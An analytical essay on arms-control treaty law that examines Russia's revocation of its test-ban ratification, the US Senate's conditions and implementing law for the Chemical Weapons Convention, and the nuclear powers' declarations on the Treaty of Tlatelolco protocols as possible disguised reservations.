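Russia ratified the treaty in June 2000. In October 2023 President Putin suggested cancelling the ratification to match the American position, and on 2 November he signed a law doing so. The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* page in the Dutch government's treaty database shows a change to Russia's entry on 14 November. Russia remained a signatory and kept its monitoring stations running.

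When Russia revoked its ratification, it did not use the treaty's withdrawal clause, which requires six months' notice and a statement of extraordinary events, because the treaty was not in force. The revocation left nine of the 44 states listed in Annex 2 without a ratification: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Other governments have continued to join, most recently Tonga, which signed and ratified on 7 July 2026 without a reservation, but ratifications by states outside Annex 2 cannot bring the treaty into force.

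The dispute over very small tests had also returned. In 2019 the director of the American Defense Intelligence Agency, Robert Ashley, said that Russia was probably not observing the zero-yield standard, which Russia denied. On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary, Chris Wright, described the planned tests as "noncritical" explosions, which the treaty would allow. Trump continued to say that Russia and China were testing secretly. If he meant very small tests, testing on an equal basis could include experiments that the United States has always considered forbidden. Putin responded in November by asking officials for proposals on preparing to test.

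In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a yield-producing nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide it. China rejected the accusation. The organisation that runs the test-ban treaty's monitoring network replied that it had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear weapon test that day. It later reported two very small seismic events twelve seconds apart, far below the yield of roughly 500 tons at which it can reliably identify a nuclear test.

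The evidence published in February 2026 therefore neither proved nor ruled out the accusation. A clearer definition would not have helped, because even a test everyone agreed was forbidden might be too small to identify from a distance. The treaty allows inspectors to visit a suspected site, but only once it is in force, which requires both the United States and China to ratify it.

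## American ratification conditions and implementing law for the Chemical Weapons Convention

Article XXII of the Chemical Weapons Convention bars reservations to its Articles, and the United States made none when it ratified in April 1997. Instead, the Senate attached 28 conditions to its consent. Eighteen months later Congress passed an implementing law that allows the President to refuse an inspection, keeps chemical samples inside the country and excuses some factories from declaring what they make. Most of the conditions are consistent with the treaty, but the power to refuse inspections is not, and Article XXII would have prohibited it as a reservation. Because a government does not have to submit its domestic laws to the other parties for acceptance, they had no formal occasion to object.

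### How the treaty got 74 votes

The Convention was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997, with or without the United States. The White House had withdrawn it from a Senate vote in September 1996 after Robert Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, warned senators against "illusory" arms deals, according to Smithson's *Still Rudderless* (1999). Dole endorsed the treaty on the eve of the second attempt at a vote.

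By then its supporters and opponents had negotiated a resolution almost as long as the treaty. The Arms Control Association's *Summary of the Senate Resolution of Ratification* lists 28 agreed conditions and five others, later dropped, that it calls "killer" conditions because they would have kept the President from ratifying. On 24 April the Senate consented by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed.

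The U.S. Senate's resolution (1997) makes its 28 conditions binding on the President. Most require him to certify something to Congress, report to it or limit U.S. spending on the treaty. Only the first requires him to inform all the other parties. President Clinton promised to carry out all 28, but added in his *Message to the Senate on the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) that a condition "cannot alter the allocation of authority and responsibility under the Constitution".

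A condition can commit the United States to conduct that the treaty forbids even if the other parties never receive it. The table therefore compares what seven conditions and the most disputed parts of the 1998 law require with what the Convention allows.

| American provision | Treaty text concerned | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Condition 1: the Senate may make reservations despite Article XXII | Article XXII | A claim about American constitutional law |
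| Condition 17: no such clauses in future treaties | None | Advice to American negotiators and later Senates |
| Condition 25: major arms limits only by treaty | None | A domestic matter |
| Condition 15: limits on assistance | Article X(7) | A permitted choice |
| Condition 28 and section 305: search warrants | Verification Annex, Part X | Permitted for challenge inspections; less clear for routine ones |
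| Condition 26: riot control agents | Article I(5) | A reading, doubtful in some cases |
| Condition 18 and section 304: samples stay in the country | Verification Annex, Part II | In substance a reservation to an Annex |
| Section 402: which mixtures count | Rules on declaring industrial chemicals | A strained reading |
| Section 307: the President may refuse an inspection | Article IX; Verification Annex, Part X | In substance a prohibited reservation |

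### The Senate's claim to make reservations anyway

Condition 1 required the President to certify that he had told every other party that the Senate "reserves the right" to consent subject to reservations, despite Article XXII. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) explains, in a list of draft conditions printed with the hearings, that the condition asserts the Senate's constitutional right "but does not exercise it".

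The condition appears to state American law correctly. The Constitution gives the Senate the power to consent to a treaty or refuse, and a clause that the President accepted in Geneva cannot take away the Senate's power to set terms. But those terms do not bind other governments. Even with the condition in place, if the Senate had consented subject to a reservation to Article IX, the President could only have declined to ratify or ratified with a reservation that the treaty prohibits.

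The claim also came too late to affect the convention's existing text, because a state can make a reservation only when it joins. The Arms Control Association expected the claim to be relevant when the Senate considered amendments, which condition 6 requires the President to submit to the Senate.

In condition 17, the U.S. Senate cited Henry Cabot Lodge, a senator at the turn of the twentieth century, who described Senate reservations as proposals "offered at a later stage of the negotiation" by the other half of the American treaty-making power. The Senate complained that Presidents had begun to agree to clauses that inhibit it from making such proposals, and recalled that its Foreign Relations Committee had objected in the late 1950s and again in the early 1990s. It took the view that its earlier consents to treaties with no-reservations clauses should not count as precedents, that American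 negotiators should not agree to such clauses, and that the Senate should not consent to them in future.

Lodge's argument works well for a treaty with one partner, who can accept the Senate's proposal, reject it or make a counter-offer, but badly for a convention that more than 65 states had already ratified, most of them expecting everyone to accept the same Articles. Those governments had in effect rejected any American proposal for an exemption when they agreed on Article XXII. The Senate can fairly complain that it receives a finished text, which it can only accept or reject. Negotiators could meet much of that complaint by consulting senators before they settle on a no-reservations clause.

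Condition 17 is a "sense of the Senate", which does not bind later senators or the President. It already conflicted with American practice, because the United States had signed the test-ban treaty, which also prohibits reservations, seven months earlier.

In Condition 25, the Senate declared that it would consider any agreement limiting American forces "in a militarily significant manner" only as a treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote. A 1961 law also allowed simple majorities of both houses to approve such limits. The choice does not affect other parties' rights, but the treaty route lets 34 senators block an agreement and so demand terms for approving it.

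### Assistance and search warrants

Opponents of the Convention feared that Article X would oblige the United States to send protective equipment to Cuba or Iran. Condition 15 bars the United States from contributing to the voluntary fund in Article X(7)(a). It also rules out advance agreements to supply help to governments that American law excludes from certain military and economic aid, and limits other help for those governments to medical antidotes and treatment.

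Article X of the convention permits condition 15. Each party undertakes to provide assistance through the OPCW, but it can do so by declaring what it might offer if the organisation appeals for help. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee used that reading to reassure doubtful members. A state that chooses one of the methods a treaty offers does not modify the treaty, so condition 15 would have been unobjectionable even if the United States had announced it to every party.

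Condition 28 deals with the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. If the owner of a site refuses entry for a challenge inspection, the government must obtain a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. For a routine inspection of a declared plant, it needs only an administrative warrant from a magistrate judge. Congress repeated the rule for challenge inspections in section 305 of the implementing law. Title 22 of the U.S. Code requires the government to give the judge the requesting state's evidence and any other evidence that a violation has occurred or is occurring.

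The Convention's drafters anticipated conflicts between inspections and constitutional protections. Paragraph 41 of the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* requires the inspected state to allow "the greatest degree of access", taking into account its constitutional obligations on property and searches and seizures. The state may not use this paragraph to conceal a violation. If it gives less than full access, paragraph 42 requires it to make every reasonable effort to resolve the compliance concern in another way.

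The Convention permits the warrant rule as a limit on access, but the rule could cause trouble in practice. The inspected state must provide access within 108 hours of the inspectors' arrival. A requesting state that relies on secret intelligence may not want to share enough of it to show probable cause. If the judge refused the warrant, the United States would still have to offer other evidence, such as interviews, records or samples taken at the fence.

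The Convention's text gives less support to the warrant requirement for routine inspections. Paragraph 41 applies to challenge inspections, while the general rules in Part II of the Annex give inspectors a right to "unimpeded access" to the site. An administrative warrant is easier to get than a criminal one, so a conflict is unlikely. But if a judge refused one, the United States could not rely on paragraph 41.

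### Tear gas and combatants

In Article I(5), reprinted in *Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law* by India's National Authority CWC, parties agree not to use riot control agents "as a method of warfare". The Convention does not define "method of warfare". Article II(9) permits toxic chemicals for law enforcement, "including domestic riot control".

Condition 26 required the President to certify that the Convention does not restrict American use of riot control agents, even against combatants, in three situations. The first is a peacetime operation in a conflict to which the United States is not a party, and the Senate gave Somalia, Bosnia and Rwanda as examples. The second is peacekeeping with the consent of the host government, and the third is peacekeeping in which the UN Security Council has authorised force. The condition also forbids the President to alter Executive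 Order 11850 of April 1975, which put into effect President Ford's policy on tear gas, with its exception for defensive uses in war.

Any reservation to Article I would be void, so condition 26 can be lawful only as an interpretation. That interpretation is reasonable for the first two situations, because using tear gas to disperse a crowd around a food convoy, when the force is not fighting a war, is closer to policing than to warfare. It is weaker for the third, because the Security Council can authorise operations that involve sustained combat. A practical objection is that soldiers under gas attack may not know at once that it is only tear gas, and may respond with something worse.

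The clause protecting the executive order is the hardest to defend, because the order permits some uses by American forces against an enemy in war. The United States can argue that rescuing a pilot is defensive and not a method of warfare, but the treaty makes no exception for defence. The Arms Control Association thought the wording had been "crafted in an attempt to avoid a direct conflict" with Article I(5) and called the result a grey area that some parties might question.

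The Senate handled the dispute over Article XI(2), which concerns restrictions on trade in chemicals, more carefully than the one over tear gas. Some senators feared that other parties would use the article to attack Western export controls. Condition 7 therefore required the President to obtain confirmation from every member of the Australia Group, about thirty states that coordinate those controls, that it considered the controls compatible with the Convention. An interpretation shared by about thirty governments carries more weight than one the Senate wrote alone and sent only to the President. The United States could have sought similar agreement about tear gas.

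### Samples that may not leave the country

Condition 18 required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States would be sent to a foreign laboratory. Section 304 of the implementing law, now codified in the U.S. Code, prohibits such transfers without exception.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *General Rules of Verification*, inspectors should analyse samples on site where possible. If they think it necessary, they "shall" transfer samples to laboratories that the OPCW has designated. The Director-General chooses among those laboratories, and at least two must analyse each sample.

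These paragraphs do not require a laboratory to be foreign. If the OPCW had certified two American laboratories, it could use them and comply with both the treaty and the American law. But the treaty lets the Director-General choose the laboratories, and the American rule excludes every laboratory outside the United States. The rule therefore changes the legal effect of the text rather than only interpreting it.

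The rule is in an Annex, however, and Article XXII permits reservations to the Annexes if they are compatible with the Convention's object and purpose. The United States appears to have attached the condition on samples to the instrument of ratification it deposited, which would make it a reservation in form as well. Whether the reservation is permitted would then depend on how much the Convention relies on independent analysis.

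The American case is strongest if inspectors can analyse most samples on site and send the rest to certified American laboratories. But Smithson points out that other governments would doubt American analysis of American samples, just as Washington would doubt a suspected cheat's analysis of its own. She adds that the inspectors' portable equipment was too limited to identify many chemicals, so they might need a full laboratory in the cases that matter most. American officials suggested giving the OPCW a mobile laboratory. Smithson thought this unlikely to work, because the OPCW's governing bodies would have to approve it and many governments had already supported weakening the inspectors' equipment.

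The ban on exporting samples causes a greater problem if another state adopts it. If that state has fewer than two certified laboratories, the ban would make off-site analysis impossible under the treaty's procedure. Joseph Biden, then a senator and a supporter of the treaty, warned that the exemption "opens a huge loophole for countries that may violate this [C]onvention". The ban is probably incompatible with the Convention's purpose, though the question is close enough that a government could defend it in good faith.

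The treaty already contained a narrower protection. During a challenge inspection, the inspected state may limit the analysis to checking for chemicals on the control lists or the substances they break down into. A company's trade secrets would then be fairly safe even if a foreign laboratory did the analysis.

### The President's power to refuse an inspection

In October 1998 the U.S. Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* as part of an omnibus spending bill. Because the bill covered many other subjects, the votes of 333 to 95 in the House and 65 to 29 in the Senate do not show how many members supported the act's exemptions.

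Much of the Act uses options the treaty provides. For example, the treaty allows a party to object to individual inspectors, and section 303 sets out what the President should consider when doing so. Another section excludes financial, pricing, research and patent data from inspections "unless required by the Convention". Congress did not include that qualification in the sample rule or section 307.

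Section 306 of the Act makes it an offence to wilfully delay inspectors or refuse them entry. Under section 307, "the President may deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States" if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security interests. He must use this power in a way "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons". Critics have discussed it mainly in connection with challenge inspections, but the words "any facility" also cover routine ones.

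The Convention protects military secrets through managed access, which limits what inspectors see after they arrive. The inspected state may shroud equipment or limit inspectors to some of the buildings, which the inspectors choose, but it "shall provide access within the requested perimeter". Those provisions do not allow it to refuse the inspection.

Some Clinton administration officials described section 307 as standard language that would protect the country against frivolous inspection requests. The treaty already lets the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop such requests, whereas section 307 lets the President decide alone. When the United States first proposed challenge inspections, in 1984, its draft gave the inspected state no right to refuse.

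Section 307 thus gives the President the power that state A wanted in the earlier example of a weapons ban with inspectors. Article XXII would have barred a reservation claiming that power, but Congress achieved much the same practical result through a law that no other party had to accept.

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention binds the United States in full, so a President who refused a challenge inspection would breach the Convention even though American law allowed it. Guideline 1.5.2 of the Guide to Practice does not cover statements that only explain how a state will carry out a treaty at home and do not purport to affect its obligations to other parties. A right to exclude inspectors would affect the other parties, so the United States could not treat it as a matter of internal implementation. Nor does a statute modify a treaty, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention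 on the Law of Treaties, a state may not invoke its internal law to justify failing to perform one.

Condition 22 capped the regular American contribution to the OPCW at $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, "notwithstanding any provision of the Convention". Under the Convention, a party that falls too far behind on its contributions loses its vote unless the cause is beyond its control. In condition 20 the Senate argued that Congress's spending decisions are beyond the control of the executive branch and that the United States should therefore keep its vote. But other parties deal with the United States as a single state, and a state can hardly claim that its own legislature's spending decisions are beyond its control.

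The United States can also avoid a breach more easily under the refusal power than under the sample rule. Section 307 provides that the President "may" refuse, so every President can comply with the Convention by never using the power. The sample rule in Section 304 leaves no discretion, so if the Director-General chose a laboratory in Finland for an American sample, officials would have to break either the law or the treaty.

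### Which plants must declare

The Convention requires industry to declare dangerous chemicals above set quantities, and the declared plants are open to routine inspection. Schedule 3 of the treaty lists chemicals that could be used in weapons but also have large industrial uses. A plant need not declare a mixture that contains only a low concentration of such a chemical.

According to Smithson, representatives of American industry and government had informally agreed with other governments and the OPCW that "low" meant up to 30 per cent. Section 402 of the Act raised the limit to 80 per cent. A factory producing large amounts of a 60 per cent solution of a Schedule 3 chemical would have had to declare it under the 30 per cent limit but not under the 80 per cent limit.

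Because the 30 per cent figure rested on an informal understanding and not on the treaty text, the Act can be defended as interpreting an open term rather than departing from the treaty. But "low concentration" is not a reasonable description of a mixture that is three-quarters phosgene. The American figure also reduced what Americans could learn about other countries. Senator Pete Domenici argued that it would help proliferators hide weapons work in industrial plants, and Smithson cites the commercial fronts of the Iraqi and Soviet biological weapons programmes as precedents.

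The chemical industry had not asked for the exemptions. Its main association had supported ratification and called the inspection burden "reasonable and acceptable".

### The case for accepting the exemptions

The best defence of the conditions is that they brought the United States into the treaty. According to Smithson, the country had the second-largest stock of chemical weapons and the largest chemical industry in the world. Twenty-six senators opposed even the final text, and eight more defections would have defeated it. Several of the conditions, such as the finding that the Convention would not have prevented the 1995 sarin attack in Tokyo, imposed no burden on other parties.

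This defence is weaker for section 307, which is not among the 28 conditions. Jonathan Tucker (2001), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention: Has It Enhanced U.S. Security?*, reports that the Clinton administration had accepted the legislation as part of a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification. Even if it did, the Act passed after the Senate had voted and almost eighteen months after the United States became a party. Opponents still had leverage, because the government could not collect declarations from private companies without a law.

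The administration also argued that the refusal power would do no harm because no President would use it, and there is no public record that any President has. Domenici answered that an unused power "merely opens the door for other nations to follow our lead". If no President would use the power, it is also unclear why Congress needed it, since managed access already protects secret installations.

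Because Article XXII bars reservations, the other parties can still treat an American refusal of a challenge inspection as a violation, demand an explanation and take the matter to the Executive Council. Had the treaty allowed the United States to reserve against these inspections, a refusal would have been lawful. But a reservation would have reached every party through the depositary, with a twelve-month period for objections, as happened with the American reservation on incendiary weapons. Governments that disliked the Act could only complain through diplomatic channels, and since no one had applied section 307, they had no refusal to complain about.

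### Late declarations

The Act's slow passage caused more immediate trouble than its contents. Parties had to declare their industrial facilities within 30 days of the Convention taking effect for them. The United States declared its military sites, but without a law it had no industrial declaration to submit. After the Act passed, federal agencies argued about which of them would be in charge until Clinton settled the matter by executive order in June 1999. The declaration reached the OPCW in early May 2000, three years late.

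Until then inspectors could not make routine visits to American chemical plants. By mid-June 1999 they had carried out 120 inspections at commercial plants elsewhere, and the European Union was bearing most of the burden. Italy, China, France and Germany threatened in the Executive Council to stop inspections in their own countries. Tucker reports that European states did refuse additional inspections in 1999 until the United States complied. Iran, which was also late, could cite the American example.

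Reciprocity worked, if imperfectly, in this case. A chemical company in Germany competes with one in Texas, so the German government had an immediate reason to object when only the German company had to open its plant to inspectors. The power to refuse inspections had never been used, so it had not harmed any company or ministry in a comparable way.

### The exemptions spread

Smithson wrote in 1999 that two countries had already told José Bustani, the head of the OPCW, that they would copy the American ban on sending samples abroad. In 2001 Tucker wrote that India and Russia had "initiated steps to duplicate" the American provisions.

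Indian law confirms the first half of Tucker's account. In August 2000 India's Parliament passed *The Chemical Weapons Convention Act, 2000* (2000), most of which came into force in July 2005. Section 4 allows the government to deny a request to inspect a chemical weapons production facility if it considers the inspection against India's national security or economic interests. Section 19(7), in the National Authority CWC's *Inspection, Search, Seizure and Forfeiture*, uses almost the same words as the American rule to forbid analysis of inspectors' samples in any laboratory outside India.

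India's power to refuse inspections is broader than section 307 because it also protects economic interests, which are not part of the treaty's rules on access. It is narrower because it covers only chemical weapons production facilities, while the American power covers any facility. To use section 4 to block a challenge inspection of an undeclared site, the Indian government would apparently have to concede that the site was a weapons plant. Section 4 conflicts more clearly with Article V, which requires parties to open their declared production facilities to systematic inspection.

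The influence of the American example on India and Russia is harder to establish. The wording and timing of India's law suggest that its drafters consulted the American Act, but India also had its own reasons for wanting such powers, having declared a stockpile after years of denying that it had one. For Russia, the evidence is Tucker's report that it had begun to copy the exemptions, which does not show that it enacted them.

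Other governments also copied American practices that no statute required. During early inspections, American officials limited how many munitions inspectors could tag for sampling and would not let them weigh containers of chemical agent. Smithson reports that Russia and South Korea then repeated the American arguments on tagging and sampling almost word for word, and that India objected to weighing equipment. Her account relies partly on anonymous interviews, but it fits the pattern in the Indian Act. It also suggests that repealing the exemptions alone would not have restored the inspections the negotiators had planned.

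### The inspection that nobody has requested

There is still no public record of a request for a challenge inspection, so neither the American nor the Indian government has had occasion to refuse one.

The 28 conditions were meant to make the United States enforce the Convention strictly. Under condition 13, if the President determines that a party is violating the Convention in a way that threatens American security, he must urgently seek a challenge inspection. American intelligence officials told Congress that Iran still had several thousand tons of chemical agent, yet Tucker found in 2001 that the United States had never requested a challenge inspection there. The duty begins only when the President makes a formal determination, so an administration can make accusations without triggering it.

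Tucker suggested that Washington may have held back to avoid revealing its intelligence, or because it feared that Iran would demand an inspection in the United States in return. He thought section 307 would make matters worse, because a state that had reserved the power to refuse an inspection would be badly placed to criticise Iran for refusing one. He proposed that President George W. Bush promise not to use the power while in office, so that the United States could request an inspection without giving the other side an excuse to refuse.

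Even without Section 307, other obstacles to challenge inspections would have remained. China, Cuba, India, Iran, Pakistan and Russia argued that a state must exhaust consultations before requesting one, although the treaty makes consultation an alternative, not a precondition. The longer states went without making a request, the more the first one would look like an accusation. Section 307 is probably a minor cause of states' reluctance to make requests, since states without such a law made none either. If a government does request an inspection in the United States, the President will have to choose between admitting the inspectors and openly breaking Article IX.

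## The nuclear powers' declarations on the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free zone

The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco makes Latin America and the Caribbean a nuclear-weapon-free zone and bars reservations. In one of its protocols, the nuclear powers promise not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members. Because of the ban on reservations, they called their qualifications declarations. Britain and the Soviet Union accepted the protocol but claimed a right to reconsider it if a member committed aggression with a nuclear power's support. Both statements are best read as disguised reservations, while the American statement is closer to a real interpretation. France added a clause under which any state that contests its declaration loses the protection of the French promise.

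### The treaty and its two protocols

Under Article 1, the parties may not test, use, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or allow another country to station them on their territory. They also may not encourage such acts or take part in them in any way. Pintat (2003) explained to the French Senate in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères* that the ban on stationing goes beyond the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a nuclear power keep weapons in a non-nuclear state as long as it retains control of them.

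Article 28 (Article 27 until amendments in 1992 changed the numbering) forbids reservations. Hesitant states could instead ratify the treaty without being bound until every state in the region had ratified it, the outside powers had ratified its protocols, and all the parties had concluded inspection agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Any state could waive those conditions and be bound at once, and eleven had done so by 1969. OPANAL, the agency that oversees the treaty, says in its *Contribution of the Agency for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a submission to a United Nations study, that Argentina, Brazil and Chile joined mainly because the 1992 amendments simplified the inspection system. Every party could ratify those amendments, so the three states did not need private exemptions. Cuba became the thirty-third and last party in 2002.

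Two protocols extend the treaty to outside powers. Under Protocol I, the United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands apply the ban to their territories in the region. Under Protocol II, the five nuclear powers promise to respect the zone as the treaty defines it, not to contribute to violations of the treaty's Article 1 and, in the protocol's Article 3, not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the parties. OPANAL points out that the ban on reservations covers Protocol II but not Protocol I.

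### What each nuclear power declared

The table compares the five governments' statements with the promise in Article 3 of Protocol II. The British text is in *Treaty for the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Latin America* (1970), in the United Nations Treaty Series. The others are in *Verdrag tot verbod van kernwapens in Latijns-Amerika* (1998), in the Tractatenblad, the Dutch government's official treaty series.

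| Government | Signed / ratified | Declaration | Effect on the promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1967 / 1969 | "Free to reconsider" how far Protocol II commits it after aggression by a party with a nuclear-weapon state's support | Adds an exception |
| United States | 1968 / 1971 | An armed attack by a party with a nuclear-weapon state's help would be incompatible with that party's duties under Article 1 | No express exception, but implies that the attacker has broken the bargain |
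| France | 1973 / 1974 | The promise does not hinder the full exercise of self-defence | Adds an exception that requires no nuclear-armed ally |
| China | 1973 / 1974 | Will never use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the region, or send them through it | Adds a duty |
| Soviet Union | 1978 / 1979 | May reconsider if a party acts against its non-nuclear status or commits aggression with a nuclear power's backing, or if another nuclear power breaks Protocol II | Adds several exceptions |

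The British exception would apply if a member invaded a neighbour with a nuclear power's support, even if no one brought nuclear weapons into the conflict. Argentina had not yet ratified the treaty when it seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, so Britain owed it nothing under Protocol II. If Argentina had ratified, the British exception would not have applied, because no nuclear power supported the invasion, but a self-defence exception like the French one would have.

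France's exception is also broad because the United Nations Charter already forbids a state to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. If Article 3 gives way whenever France acts in self-defence, it prohibits very little that the Charter allows. France can reply that no treaty takes away the right of self-defence, but a state can give up a particular weapon even for its own defence, as every party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has done.

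Under the last Soviet exception, a member could lose its protection through no fault of its own. If the United States had broken Protocol II, the Soviet Union could have reconsidered its promise to Mexico. Some reservations to the Geneva Protocol had a similar effect, since a gas attack by one state could release the reserving state from its duties towards that state's allies.

China did not reserve a right to reconsider, and it attached a long attack on the superpowers' nuclear policies. The other four governments used their declarations to extend the Article 3 promise to the territories covered by Protocol I.

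### Transit and the limits of the zone

The treaty does not mention the passage of nuclear-armed ships and aircraft. The commission of Latin American states that drafted it recorded in its final act that each party may decide whether to allow transit. The United States and France cited this interpretation when they joined Protocol II. An internal American paper, published in the U.S. Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume E–2*, explained that the statement would preserve American "freedom of action" to negotiate transit.

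The Soviet Union declared when it signed that allowing transit in any form would violate Article 1. In 1978, the U.S. Department of State told its embassies in London and Paris that the negotiators had explicitly rejected a ban on granting transit (*Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassies*). American officials could not tell whether the Soviet government was making a legal claim or giving a political warning. They urged the Soviet government not to repeat the statement, drafted a reply for Mexico, the depositary, to circulate, and asked Britain and France to send similar replies. The Soviet statement on ratification left out transit. In April 1982, after the United States had ratified Protocol I, the Soviet government sent Mexico a note restating its view.

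The American reading is better supported, because the text does not address the question and the drafters recorded the same interpretation. Both sides still made real interpretive declarations, since they disagreed about what the zone's members might permit and neither asked to be excused from a duty the text clearly imposed on it.

When Cuba signed the treaty in March 1995, it complained that American ships carrying nuclear weapons passed through the Cuban territory that the United States occupied. It declared that solving this problem should in future be a condition of its remaining in the treaty.

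Governments also disagreed about where the zone ends. Article 3 defines a party's territory to include its territorial sea and any other space over which it exercises sovereignty "in accordance with its own legislation" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026). Some Latin American governments then claimed 200 nautical miles of sea. Britain, the United States, France and the Soviet Union declared that they recognised only legislation consistent with international law.

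The Soviet and French declarations on Article 4(2) are hard to treat as interpretations, because the article's wording is clear. It extends the zone far into the oceans, to 20° west in the Atlantic and 115° west in the Pacific, once the treaty's conditions for full effect are met. The Soviet Union declared that signing Protocol II did not mean accepting that the treaty could apply beyond its members' own territory, airspace and territorial waters. France refused to accept the larger zone when it signed Protocol I.

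OPANAL describes both refusals as de facto reservations, but their legal status differs. France attached its refusal to Protocol I, where the ban on reservations does not apply, and called its list "réserves" and interpretive declarations. In the same list, France reserved the right to move nuclear weapons through its Caribbean and South American territories on the way to other French territories. A party that objects to either point has to show that it is incompatible with the protocol's object and purpose. The Soviet refusal concerned Protocol II, where the ban does apply, so it is prohibited if it counts as a reservation.

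### Telling a declaration from a disguised reservation

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has no rules on interpretive declarations, so the test for distinguishing them from reservations comes from the Guide to Practice (Centre for International Law text). Under guidelines 1.2 to 1.3.2, the classification depends on the legal effect the state seeks, and the statement's label is only some evidence of that effect. Where a treaty bars reservations, guideline 1.3.3 presumes that a statement is not a reservation unless it would change the state's own obligations.

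In 1977 a tribunal applied the effect test in an arbitration between Britain and France over their seabed boundary. Under Article 6 of the 1958 Convention on the Continental Shelf, the boundary between neighbours is a line equally distant from both coasts, unless they agree otherwise or "special circumstances" justify another line. When France joined, it declared that it would not accept an equidistant line in certain areas where it believed special circumstances existed, including the Bay of Granville, near the Channel Islands.

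France called this statement a reservation, while Britain argued that it only interpreted the words "special circumstances". The tribunal could examine whether an interpretation was correct, but a reservation would prevent Article 6 from applying between the two countries in those areas.

The tribunal agreed with France. It found that the statement was partly interpretive, but that France had accepted Article 6 only on condition that the other state accepted its list of areas, whether or not the list was correct. The ruling gained France little, because the tribunal thought customary law led to much the same result as Article 6.

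The award suggests testing a declaration by asking whether the state would give up its position if a court held its reading of the treaty to be wrong. A state that is only interpreting a treaty has to accept that it may be mistaken. The British statement on Tlatelolco fails this test because it does not depend on any reading of Article 3. Britain said that it would be free to reconsider, but identified no words in the protocol that gave it that freedom. The general law on breach does not provide it either, because a conventional attack, though illegal under the Charter, does not violate a treaty about nuclear weapons. The Soviet right to reconsider fails the test for the same reason.

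The American statement differs because it does interpret a provision, Article 1 of the treaty. The interpretation is sound if the state assisting a member's attack brings nuclear weapons, since the member would be taking part in their use or possession. It is doubtful if the assisting state sends only tanks. The United States did not say what would follow from a violation, and a court could correct the American interpretation without changing the American commitment. The presumption in guideline 1.3.3 that the statement is not a reservation therefore probably holds. One reason for doubt is that the internal American paper called the statement "an integral part of our ratification", which suggests that American consent may have depended on it.

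France made its consent conditional. It warned at the end of its declaration on Protocol II that, if any party contests the declaration even in part, the treaty and the protocol will have no effect between France and that party. Under guideline 1.4, such a declaration is subject to the rules on reservations, so the treaty's ban on reservations should apply to it. Despite this ban, Pintat described the statements on Protocol II by France and other states as "réserves et déclarations interprétatives".

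France used the same label in 2000, when it ratified the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which also bars reservations. It declared that provisions on war crimes concerned only conventional weapons. Burroughs (2000), in *The French “Interpretative Declaration” Regarding Nuclear Weapons*, found nothing in the Statute to support this.

### How the presumption helps and harms the treaty

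The presumption that such statements are not reservations helps the zone's members by keeping the nuclear powers bound. If the British statement is only an interpretation, Article 3 is unchanged and Britain must obey it. If it is a reservation, it is invalid, but under the Guide Britain can then announce that it does not intend to be bound by Protocol II without the reservation, and the members could lose the whole promise. The presumption also means that governments don't have to treat every awkward sentence as an attack on the treaty.

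But the presumption that a declaration is not a reservation rewards governments for choosing their words carefully. The other parties must accept or reject a reservation, and the twelve-month limit gives them a reason to decide. A declaration sets no deadline, and a government that made one can go on planning as if it had an exemption. Some states later joined the Mine Ban Treaty, which also bars reservations, with declarations about assisting allies that use mines. The presumption is most valuable where a court can look behind the label, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Belilos*, but no court has automatic jurisdiction over Britain's nuclear planning.

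Other parties can object that a declaration is really a reservation. In a draft note, the Council of the EU (2024) objected to a Belarusian declaration on the protocol against migrant smuggling because it excluded part of an article and so "amounts to a reservation". Under the terms of the French declaration on Protocol II, a member of the Latin American zone that sent France such a note would lose France's promise not to use nuclear weapons against it.

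Treating Russia's statement as a reservation might even deprive it of effect, because a state that makes a reservation on signing must confirm it when it ratifies. The declaration that the Tractatenblad prints with the Soviet ratification only extends the Soviet promise to the territories under Protocol I, and the 1982 note confirming the earlier position came too late to be a new reservation. This argument fails if the Soviet statement of December 1978 reasserted the right to reconsider.

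### OPANAL's campaign

The zone's members have protested both separately and together. In December 1993 Argentina rejected the statement Britain had made about the Falkland Islands, South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands when Britain joined the protocols. Britain replied that it had no doubts about its sovereignty over them. Both governments claim the islands, but neither disputed that they should be free of nuclear weapons.

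The joint campaign began on 19 November 2014, when OPANAL's General Conference asked its Secretary-General for a plan to persuade the outside powers to review or withdraw their declarations. Besides asking for withdrawal, OPANAL drafted an "adjustment" for each disputed paragraph, a short text that the agency and the government concerned would both sign. The Guide to Practice lists supplementary agreements of this kind as an alternative to interpretive declarations.

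For Russia and France, the new text on the larger zone would replace the old paragraph. It would state that the zone involves no claim to sovereignty or jurisdiction over the sea and is consistent with the law of the sea. This addresses the legal objection well, though it would not satisfy a navy that wants no nuclear restrictions on the high seas.

A second Russian text would replace the right to reconsider. The British and American paragraphs on assisted attacks would remain on the record, with the adjustment as their agreed interpretation. Under that interpretation, a breach of Article 1 or of Protocol II would "imply a rupture" of the treaty regime. The drafts do not mention conventional aggression. Britain could still argue that a member had forfeited its protection by taking part in using nuclear weapons, but it would be much harder to argue this after a conventional invasion.

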